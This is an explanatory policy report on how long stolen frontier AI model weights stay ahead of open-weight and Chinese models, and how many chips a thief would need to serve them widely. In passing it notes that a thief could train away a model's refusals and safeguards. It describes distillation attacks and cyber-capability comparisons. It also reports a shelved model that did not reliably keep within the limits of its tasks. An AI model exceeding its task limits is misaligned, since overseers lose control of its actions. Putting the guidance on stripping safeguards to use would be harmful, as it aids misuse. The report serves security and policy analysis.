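# How fast a stolen AI model goes out of date, and how long a thief needs to gather the chips to run it widely

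## What a thief gets with stolen weights, and what is still missing

The weights of an AI model are the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, stored in files that can be copied like any others. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, singles them out for protection because so much spending on computing, data and training methods has gone into them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

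Copying the files doesn't give a thief the machines to run them on. A few racks of specialised chips are enough for a small group of users, but serving a whole country takes vastly more. These chips are expensive, and American export controls restrict their sale, above all to buyers in China. The stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer releases something better, rivals catch up, and eventually somebody publishes an open-weight model that is about as good as the stolen one. The claim at issue is that a thief short of chips may have a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) but be unable to serve it widely before it goes out of date. If that is true, limits on chip sales still do some good after a model has been stolen.

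### Running the model

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. It has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model reads the prompt more or less all at once, and the main limit is how fast the chip does arithmetic. In the second, decode, the model writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The chip has to fetch weights from memory again for every token, so the main limit is memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves from memory to the processor. This is why AI chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory right beside the processor. China has too little HBM, which limits how many AI chips it can make.

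An operator can reduce the cost of decode by processing many users' requests together, since reading the weights once then produces the next token for each of them. A busy service therefore costs much less to run per answer than a quiet one.

A model's inference fleet is all the installed, working chips that serve it. Analysts often measure a fleet in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would match its arithmetic performance on paper. The unit is convenient but a bit misleading for inference, because it measures arithmetic, while decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth. A chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory counts for little in H100e but can still generate answers at a decent rate.

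Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the gap between having a model's files and having the chips to run it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter item on its release in the summer of 2026, reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte per parameter, they take up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 35 of them just to hold one copy of the model, or about 18 at half a byte per parameter. Anyone with a fast connection can download the files, but hardly anyone has 35 H100s. A successful weight thief starts out in the same position as someone who downloads Kimi K3.

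### Why the theft might be worth little

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, values stolen weights at the training cost that the thief avoids. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Ord puts the fall in that cost at about 4x a year, as algorithms become more efficient and chips become cheaper. If reproducing the model would cost *C* on the day of the theft, the weights are worth *C*/4^*t* after *t* years, which is half of *C* after six months and a sixteenth after two years. The thief still has to pay for inference, and Ord expects that running the model at anything like the scale of a leading product would cost much more than the training they avoided.

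In the same essay, Ord notes that training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which the developer can use for inference once training is over. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the developer could then run "millions" of copies at once. The developer therefore has the beginnings of an inference fleet on the day it finishes training. Ord is writing about developers, but the point also bears on thieves, because someone who steals the weights instead of training the model doesn't acquire a training cluster along the way.

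Ord's argument assumes, however, that training compute levels off at about what GPT-4 needed, while inference compute per task grows 100x because models reason at length before they answer. A fleet of fixed size can then take on only 1% as many tasks. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves capability about as much as a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in training compute. By that rule, if a thief can use only a hundredth of the developer's inference compute on each question, the model will perform as though it had been trained with roughly 25 times less compute. Ord warns against relying on the formula, since the gains differ a lot from task to task. Still, it seems right that a thief with too few chips to run a reasoning model as the developer does has to choose between fewer answers and worse ones.

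The levelling-off is the less certain half of Ord's argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Sella Nevo, who directs a centre at the American research organisation RAND and works on the security of weights, quotes an estimate of $78 million for GPT-4. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they give little support to the idea that the cost a thief avoids has levelled off. Ord also describes the other possibility, in which developers use the extra inference during training, for example by letting a model reason at length and training its successor on the results. A thief who steals the successor's weights then gets the benefit of that inference without paying for it. Ord calls the effects of this path on governance more ambiguous. Either way, the thief still has to pay for the inference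 needed to run the model.

Valuing stolen weights at the training cost they save also makes sense only if the thief could have trained the model. A thief without the chips or the know-how would otherwise have had to wait for someone else to publish an equally capable model, so the theft saves that thief time.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia would make no money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Even if the thief took an unreleased model that was the best value on the market, Banerjee assumes that the developer would respond by releasing its best model and would still win on price. He can imagine another government paying $100 million or more for the weights, but he doubts that they are worth much, because the buyer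 gets little for the money if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The weights also reveal little beyond the architecture about how the developer made them. Offering the model publicly would also expose the theft, because a developer can train its model to react in a hidden way to a secret passphrase, then test the suspected copy with that passphrase.

Criminal prices give some support to the point about costs. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises findings by Google's threat analysts on "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen credentials to run models at a victim's expense. One reseller, Jet Night, asked about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. The analysts believe the business can make a profit only with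 stolen keys. On that view, these resellers are cheap because they use somebody else's chips, and they don't need the weights.

Price matters only to a thief who sells on an open market. A government that wants the model for its own ministries, or that keeps foreign competitors out, needs enough chips but doesn't have to undercut anyone. The argument from open-weight models also gets weaker the further those models lag behind. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, describe Kimi K3 as rivalling what Anthropic and OpenAI offer, which would leave little reason to steal a model of that class. But a developer's unreleased model may be well ahead of anything available. Banerjee makes an exception for this case. If OpenAI had an in-house model that made its AI research five times faster, a country that stole it could speed up its own research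 in the same way. That would take a laboratory's worth of chips, since the country wouldn't need to run a public service.

### Why people worry anyway

Nevo reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Speaking when GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were the reference points, he noted that inference usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, and he called the compute for it negligible compared with the cost of producing the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* makes the claim more cautiously, saying that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. Having the weights also frees the thief from the developer's control, since nobody monitors the thief's prompts and further training can remove the safeguards.

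When an interviewer asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives, he said it depends on the use. In a race between countries, the model's age matters, although the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would have been. Age doesn't matter to someone who wants to commit an atrocity, because a model that can help with one can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better model.

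Andrew Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China's reasons to steal have grown too. He had thought them limited until recently. But the leading models now give their users a tactical advantage, most clearly in finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has kept its model Mythos from general release. Lohn said China has to steal Mythos if it wants to know what the model can do. He added that the AI companies are more tempting targets because they hold a backlog of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities. Testing one model, or using it to search chosen targets for flaws, takes a modest number of chips.

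The broadest warning comes from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China. At the end of September 2026, he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about every known attempt to access their weights. Alexandra Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that he warned a Chinese theft could instantly wipe out America's lead in AI, and a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

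Much of this disagreement arises because Nevo counts the cost of an answer and Ord counts the cost of a fleet of chips. Suppose 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day at Nevo's price of half a cent per 1,000 tokens. That is a trillion tokens, or $5 million, a day. The total passes the $78 million cost of training GPT-4 in just over two weeks and reaches about $1.8 billion in a year. Help Net Security describes a smaller case from Google's findings, in which criminals made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call. A price per token also assumes that somebody has already bought and installed the chips, which a thief under export controls can't count on.

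Khanna warns that stolen weights could help a small group do harm and could end America's lead over China. The small group could do it with a few servers. If America's lead means having the better model, a copy ends it at a keystroke. But if the lead means using AI throughout an economy and an army, the copy changes little until China has enough chips to run it.

### Has anyone stolen weights yet?

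According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there had been no publicly documented, confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Strong defences may not be the reason, since the report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

The closest thing to an exception since then happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models for other businesses. On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Marc David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) summarises the company's update of 9 November, which added that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of customer accounts. A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026),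 uses the phrase "incomplete models". Inc. Russia lists model weights without describing them as incomplete, and connects them to a second intrusion on 24 October.

It is unclear what the qualifier covers, and this matters because files with parts missing may not run at all, whereas a half-trained model might run but perform poorly. These were customers' models on a platform for open models, so many of them were probably adaptations of weights that anyone can download. Jonathan Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes the company's statement that the intruders also ran an "unauthorized workload" on its development computers on 24 October. David notes that Fireworks links the activity to a group that sells stolen access to models.

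Other incidents reported in 2026 did not involve stolen weights. Unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos through a supplier's systems, but the Office of Rep. Latta notes in a letter on AI-discovered vulnerabilities that they obtained use of the model without its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September the three agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another so that it copies some of its abilities. China denies that its developers have used the technique unfairly. A distiller does not obtain the weights and still has to train a model, but successful distillation makes an equal model available sooner without theft, so the weights are less worth stealing.

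As far as public reports go, the finding of December 2025 still stands for the secret weights of frontier developers. Alper writes of few known cases and names none. But a theft might not be made public. A letter that the Office of Sen. Banks (2026) published in April asks AI companies what their policy is on notifying the US government if a foreign-linked actor copies their weights, and asks those without a policy to explain why. A company might also not know that its weights were stolen. The Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds break-in, which Nevo often cites, were inside their victims' networks for about 14 months before anyone caught them.

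### Lead against build time

Whether the thief's shortage of chips matters depends on two lengths of time, both measured in months from the day of the theft. The remaining lead, *L*, is the time until the thief could get an equally capable model without stealing it, by downloading an open-weight model or training its own. The build time, *B*, is the time until the thief's inference fleet reaches a stated size.

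Call that size *F*, the stock of chips that the thief already has and can spare *S*, and the monthly inflow *r*. If the inflow is steady, then

*B* = (*F* − *S*) / *r*,

or zero if *S* already covers *F*, plus whatever time it takes to install the chips and get the model working on them. With invented numbers: a thief who wants 100,000 H100e, can free 40,000 and receives 10,000 a month needs six months. If the remaining lead is nine months, that leaves three in which the thief can offer widely something it couldn't have had honestly. If the lead is four months, the model is out of date before the fleet is ready.

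*F* depends on the thief's purpose, and it can change the result more than any other term in the formula. A security service that wants to find software flaws may already have enough chips on the day of the theft. Its build time would then be close to zero, and export controls that slow the arrival of new chips would not stop it.

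## Estimating how many months the model keeps its lead

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. For 61 days it had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score per model. A Chinese model first matched GPT-5's score six months after that. A thief who had copied GPT-5's weights on release day would have had a lead of two months measured against all other models, or eight months measured against Chinese models only.

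### Whose catching up counts

We could count the stolen model's lead as over when any newer model is better, when an open-weight model is as good, or when a developer in the thief's own country has a model as good.

The lead is shortest if we count it as ending when any better model appears. That measure suits a thief who needs the best model in the world, such as a state trying to overtake the developer or a business whose customers could also buy from OpenAI. It is the wrong measure for most thieves. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 in October 2025, but someone holding GPT-5's weights couldn't run GPT-5 Pro instead, because OpenAI kept those weights secret too. They could pay for access, which would be enough for ordinary office work, but OpenAI can monitor what its customers ask and close their accounts. A thief who took the weights to avoid that supervision still has a use for them after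 a better model goes on sale.

The open-weight test suits a thief that is a criminal group or a country without a strong AI industry, such as Russia in Banerjee's example. Once an open-weight model is as good as the stolen one, the thief no longer benefits from the theft.

A Chinese ministry could presumably arrange to use a closed model from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, while a Russian ministry probably couldn't. For a Chinese thief, the lead should therefore be measured until the first open-weight or Chinese model matches the stolen one. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the first open-weight match and the first Chinese match tend to come close together, though the dates can differ. Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max only through its own service, and it scored 153.19 on the ECI in May 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company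 Z.ai published a month later, scored 152.72.

So the right comparison is with the best model that this particular thief could run without stealing. If such a model arrives *D* months after the stolen model's release, and the theft happens *t* months after the release, the remaining lead is

*L* = *D* − *t*.

For GPT-5 and a Chinese thief, *D* was eight months. Someone who took the weights three months after release (*t* = 3) would have had five months of lead left. If the theft happens before release, *t* is negative and the lead is longer than *D*.

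### How often the top score changes hands

Epoch AI calculates the ECI from more than 50 benchmarks, using its own tests and results from developers and benchmark creators. To study turnover, it looked at models that scored higher on release than every earlier model. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026. The new leaders stayed ahead for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting of them, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, led for 98 days.

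The seven-week figure understates how long a stolen model stays current, because Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, however small. GPT-5, for example, lost first place to GPT-5 Pro, from the same company, by 150.48 to 150.00, a difference too small for users to notice. No other company's model beat GPT-5 for 103 days, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.43. Epoch says that several of the leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

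The speed at which the top score rises is more useful to someone estimating *L*. According to Epoch AI, it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. An earlier Epoch estimate was about 15. Suppose the stolen model scores *M*, the best model the thief can already run honestly scores *A*, and the honest alternatives improve by *g* points a month. Then, roughly,

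*L* ≈ (*M* − *A*) / *g*.

In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had the top score, 161.29. GLM-5.2, at 152.72, was 8.6 points behind. At 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month, that gap takes a little over seven months to close.

The formula assumes that the followers improve smoothly and as fast as the leaders. In practice they improve in jumps, and one good release can end the lead months early. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 147.3 to 156.3, a range equal to nearly eight months of progress at the current rate. Comparisons between two models should be more precise, since an odd benchmark often shifts both scores in the same direction.

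### How long open-weight models take to catch up

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last day when the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. They treated an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

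That rule is generous, since a model can lose 95 comparisons out of 100 and still count as level. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. Six is probably the better number here, because a thief has no reason to swap a stolen model for one that is probably worse. The average gap of 8 points (90% interval of 7 to 11) also supports the higher figure, since it is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

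In an earlier study, Epoch estimated that the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open-weight models have since fallen slightly further behind. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a range of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

The case of GPT-5 shows what these averages leave out. The dates and scores below come from the Epoch AI table of June 2026.

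| What happened | Model and score | Date | Months after GPT-5's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any newer model scored higher | GPT-5 Pro, 150.48 | 7 October 2025 | 2.0 |
| Another company's model scored higher | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.43 | 18 November 2025 | 3.4 |
| A Chinese model scored higher | GLM-5.1, 150.67 | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| A model listed as open-weight scored higher | Kimi K2.6, 151.41 | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |

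Epoch doesn't record whether GLM-5.1 is open-weight, so the safer answer for an open-weight match is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released 13 days later. In a slightly older edition of the scores, GLM-5.1 has 149.94 and just misses, which makes Kimi K2.6 the first on both counts. Either way, the wait was a little over eight months. It could be less than six months under a looser standard, Epoch's 5% test, because Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 with a score of 148.38 and may well have passed that test against GPT-5.

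Open-weight models took more than eight months to match GPT-5, longer than Epoch's average lag of four to six months, mainly because Epoch starts counting later. It measures the lag from the last day on which the best closed model was still no better than the open one. GLM-5.1 beat both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and nothing better than GLM-5.1 existed until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025. Counted from then, GLM-5.1 was a little over four and a half months behind. A thief who took GPT-5 on release day would have started counting on 7 August. Estimating *L* for a newly released model therefore requires adding the time it spends at or near the top to Epoch's lag. Six months plus the median seven weeks gives about seven and a half months, which is close to what happened.

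The choice of index matters about as much. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older. On the ECI, the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score was Gemini 3 Pro, which is almost seven months older. The two comparisons use the same open-weight model and the same way of counting, and differ only in their mix of benchmarks.

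### China's own models

Epoch AI has also compared American and Chinese models day by day, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Since 2023 the Chinese lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months, with a mean of 7. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model beat until May 2024. When Epoch published the comparison, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, but on Epoch's later scores Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026. Chinese models took about 14 months to pass GPT-4, just over nine to pass o3 and about eight to pass GPT-5. The wait seems to have shortened, though three cases are too few to establish a trend.

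Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, thinks the gap is much shorter, at two or three months, or one generation of models, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc đang thu hẹp khoảng cách về AI với Mỹ*. The article gives no measurement to support his estimate. It also repeats a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that leading Chinese models are only 3% behind. That figure comes from a benchmark called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 83.4, according to Washington Hispanic's *China reduce a solo 3% la brecha con EE.UU. en IA*.

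Converting a 3% gap on a test into months requires knowing how fast the top score is rising. If the leaders gain 2 points a year on LiveBench, DeepSeek is more than a year behind, and if they gain 2 points a month, it is about five weeks behind. Scores also bunch together as a test gets too easy for everyone. The gap fell from 15% at the start of 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in September, which may mean that Chinese developers were catching up or that LiveBench was becoming too easy.

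Most estimates given in months are higher than Zhang's. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that, across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. It also quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned at the end of November that the lag might grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

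If a Chinese thief copies a general-purpose model on release day, a reasonable central estimate is that the model keeps its lead for eight months, with a fair range of six to ten. The low end allows for an unusually good open-weight release or a looser standard for counting another model as equal. The high end is close to the o3 case.

### Hacking skills

A thief who wants a model for one purpose should compare how well models serve that purpose. The best evidence is on cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test.

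One kind of test is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The other kind is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One of AISI's ranges is a corporate network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which puts it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

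AISI concludes from these results that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says its setup may slightly underrate the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

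AISI warns against assuming that the next open-weight models will close the gap as quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not have to match either model to be rated four to seven months behind. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

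After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested it together on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real vulnerabilities from Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't complete the hardest levels. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the best open-weight model for cyber work was GLM-5.3, which matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the top of AISI's July range. It puts GLM-5.3 around the level of the best closed models in early spring 2026, so open-weight models may have only just reached the April jumps, or may not have reached them yet.

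Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in April for its hacking skills would therefore probably have had at least six months, and quite possibly more.

### What makes the lead longer

Theft before release is the simplest case, because every month by which the thief beats the release adds a month to *L*. Developers sometimes have a model in hand for quite a while before customers do. In the data from Epoch AI, o3 has a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, nearly four months apart. A thief who had taken it in December and waited for a Chinese model to pass it would have waited 13 months instead of nine. (This is generous to the thief, since OpenAI may have improved o3 in between.)

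Some models never get a general release. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, as Lohn told the US-China commission. Published lags are little help in estimating how long such a model would keep its lead, because they only cover models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI mentions this as one reason why the four-month figure in its open-weight study may be too low. Epoch's table lists an early version of Mythos Preview but has no score for it.

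Withholding a model also prevents rivals from distilling it, as they can with GPT-5.5 by asking it questions and training on the answers. The weights of a withheld model should therefore hold their value longer than those of an equally good public one.

A developer can also release a model while restricting what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announces a model whose public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Someone who wants that ability can't get it by subscribing, but with the weights they could try to train the refusals away. For them, Astra's lead lasts until an open-weight model, or another model they control, can attack as well as the unrestricted Astra. An open-weight model could match Astra's average score across many subjects much earlier.

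When American developers pause training, newer models take longer to appear, so a stolen model stays at the top for longer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August, during which its largest planned training run was also on hold. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company then dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably keep within the limits of its tasks. For a Chinese thief, however, the lead lasts until a Chinese or open-weight model catches up, and a pause at OpenAI doesn't stop Moonshot or Z.ai from working. A pause may therefore narrow the gap between the countries without changing *L* for a model already stolen.

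If Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, fewer American releases may indirectly slow them down too, by leaving them with less to learn from. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some kind of slowdown, that neither Washington nor Beijing seems willing to follow, and that it's unclear how a slowdown would change the competition.

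A shelved model is an attractive target for thieves because it is probably better than anything on sale, its developer may never release it, and outsiders cannot distil it.

### What makes it shorter

Progress has sped up, so a lead of a given number of points now lasts less time. An 8-point lead would take 16 months to close at the old pace of 6 points a year, but takes about seven months at the new pace of 14. A thief's rivals benefit only if the developers behind the frontier speed up too, and so far they have. If open-weight developers had kept to the old pace while the frontier moved at the new one, the gap would have widened by 8 points a year, but in early 2026 the whole gap averaged 8 points.

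Distillation may explain part of how they kept up. A developer can start querying a stronger model the day it goes on sale, so industrial-scale distillation campaigns like those the NSA, FBI and CISA alleged in September 2026 would shorten *L* for any model already on the market.

It isn't known how much American help shortens the US lead over China. 80,000 Hours argues that China couldn't keep up without that help, pointing out that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI. But the help includes American chips and whatever Chinese developers learn from published research, so there could be several reasons why China is only six months behind with a sixteenth of the computing power.

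The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 fell behind on hacking. A distilled model can learn only from the answers it gets, and American developers try to block dangerous requests. If K3 did learn largely from American models, that could explain why it is close to them in ordinary programming but far behind in writing exploits. Distillation would then shorten a stolen model's lead least in the areas where a thief might most want to be ahead.

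Blocking distillation makes it harder for Chinese companies to catch up with American ones, and Ahmed lists the crackdown among the reasons their lag may grow. A longer lag increases *L*, which makes stolen weights worth more. A company that gets better at stopping distillers therefore has more reason to guard its weights.

### Equal scores, different uses

All the estimates so far treat two models as equal when their scores are equal. There are good reasons to doubt this, most of which suggest that open-weight models are further behind than they look. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI point to evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, than on public ones. This is probably because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

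Kimi K3's results depended heavily on who was testing. The day after K3 was announced, scaling01 (2026) counted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. That would put it level with one leading American model and not far behind another. The two government institutes, which tested exploit development, found it a long way behind. Both findings can be right, so a thief who wants a general assistant might reasonably give up on stolen Fable 5 weights once K3 is available, while one who wants to break into browsers would keep them.

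Long tasks also reveal differences that short ones miss. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 looked about equal on short tasks, but on AISI's simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace only up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing over a long task. Epoch AI also found a wider gap in another unusual test, which asked models to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones on that test.

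For easy work, a stolen model may have no lead even on the first day. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI gave seven American and Chinese models the same instructions for building an online coffee shop. El Financiero reports that most of them built a fully working site with only occasional design flaws. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. The same article describes Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder says he would use Anthropic if money were no object, so he thinks the American model is better, but not by enough to justify the higher bill.

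An open-weight model is now good enough even for some attacks, so a criminal who wants to carry those out has little reason to steal a model. Epoch AI describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but hadn't yet reached users. It turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

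Running costs also affect how long a stolen model is worth using. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. At the developers' list prices, each task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. List prices include the seller's profit, so they are a poor guide to how many chips each answer uses. But if even part of the price difference comes from computing, a thief who is short of chips might do better to switch to a slightly worse open-weight model and serve several times as many people. The stolen model would then stop being worth using before any other model caught up with it.

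## Working out how many chips a wide deployment needs

In the 24 hours from noon Beijing time on 27 February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran its whole public service (its website, app and paid interface for programmers) on an average of about 1,800 chips. The service used two large models, V3 and R1. DeepSeek published the day's records in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). Few companies publish this much detail about how they serve their models, and the records contain nearly everything an outsider needs to estimate *F*, the fleet size in the build-time formula.

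### From tokens to chips

The estimate starts with the use, because the use determines how many tokens the model has to read and write each day. Dividing those tokens by the number one chip can handle per second gives the work in chip-seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so dividing again gives the number of chips that would be enough if demand never varied and nothing ever broke. The last step corrects for the fact that it does. In symbols,

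*F* = *h* × (*k*/*u*) × (*I*/*p* + *O*/*d*) / 86,400,

where

- *I* is the number of input tokens a day that the chips actually have to read, and *O* the number of output tokens they write;
- *p* and *d* are the measured tokens per second per chip in prefill and in decode;
- *k* is the load at the busiest time divided by the average load;
- *u* is the share of the measured speed that the installed fleet really delivers, after breakdowns, spare machines and uneven loads;
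- *h* converts the chips into H100e.

On the day DeepSeek reported, users sent 608 billion input tokens. Many prompts began with the same text as an earlier one, so the system could reuse saved results for 342 billion of those tokens, leaving 266 billion to process. The models generated 168 billion tokens in reply. DeepSeek's speeds per eight-chip server equal about 4,000 new input tokens a second per chip in prefill and 1,850 output tokens in decode. Putting these figures into the bracket and dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 1,815 chips. DeepSeek reports an average of 226.75 servers, or 1,814 chips, but this match is weak evidence for the method because the speeds come from the same day's records. Decode took up about 58% of the chips even though there were far more input tokens than output tokens.

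The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips but the same speed at the arithmetic that matters here, so *h* is 1. DeepSeek used 278 servers at its afternoon peak, which makes *k* about 1.23. At night it moved servers over to research and training. A thief with other work for its chips could do the same, so it would lose little by owning enough for the peak.

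### The memory floor, and why crowds are cheap

Before any of this applies, the model has to fit. While it writes, it keeps intermediate results for every earlier token of the conversation, so that it doesn't have to work them out again. This stored context takes up memory alongside the weights. The smallest possible number of chips is therefore

(*W* + *c* × *s*) / *m*,

where *W* is the size of the weights, *c* the number of conversations in progress, *s* the stored context of each and *m* the memory per chip.

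R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take 671 gigabytes. *DeepSeek R1*, part of the documentation for the widely used serving software vLLM, specifies Huawei servers with a total of 1,024 gigabytes of chip memory, which leaves about 350 gigabytes for everything else. If each token of context needs 70 kilobytes, a conversation of 5,000 tokens takes about a third of a gigabyte, and at most 1,000 fit in the spare memory. A programming session that has grown to 100,000 tokens takes 7 gigabytes, so only 50 fit.

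A fleet at the memory floor can run the model, but it leaves most of its chips' capacity unused. If reading the weights once takes 20 milliseconds, the chips generate 50 tokens a second for one user. When 100 users share each read, the same chips generate nearly 5,000 tokens a second, and each user still gets about 50. The gain eventually shrinks because each conversation has its own stored context to read and the arithmetic begins to take longer than the reading.

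Most large models now need especially big batches because they are mixtures of experts. Each layer consists of many separate blocks of weights (experts), and each token passes through only a few of them (8 out of 256 in R1). A batch of 32 tokens therefore gives each expert an average of one token, which is hardly more efficient than serving a single user. DeepSeek could have held the weights on nine H800s, but it spread decode over units of 144 chips, with two or three experts on each chip, so that each expert would receive tokens from a large pool of users. A thief with a handful of servers therefore pays much more per answer than one with a few hundred.

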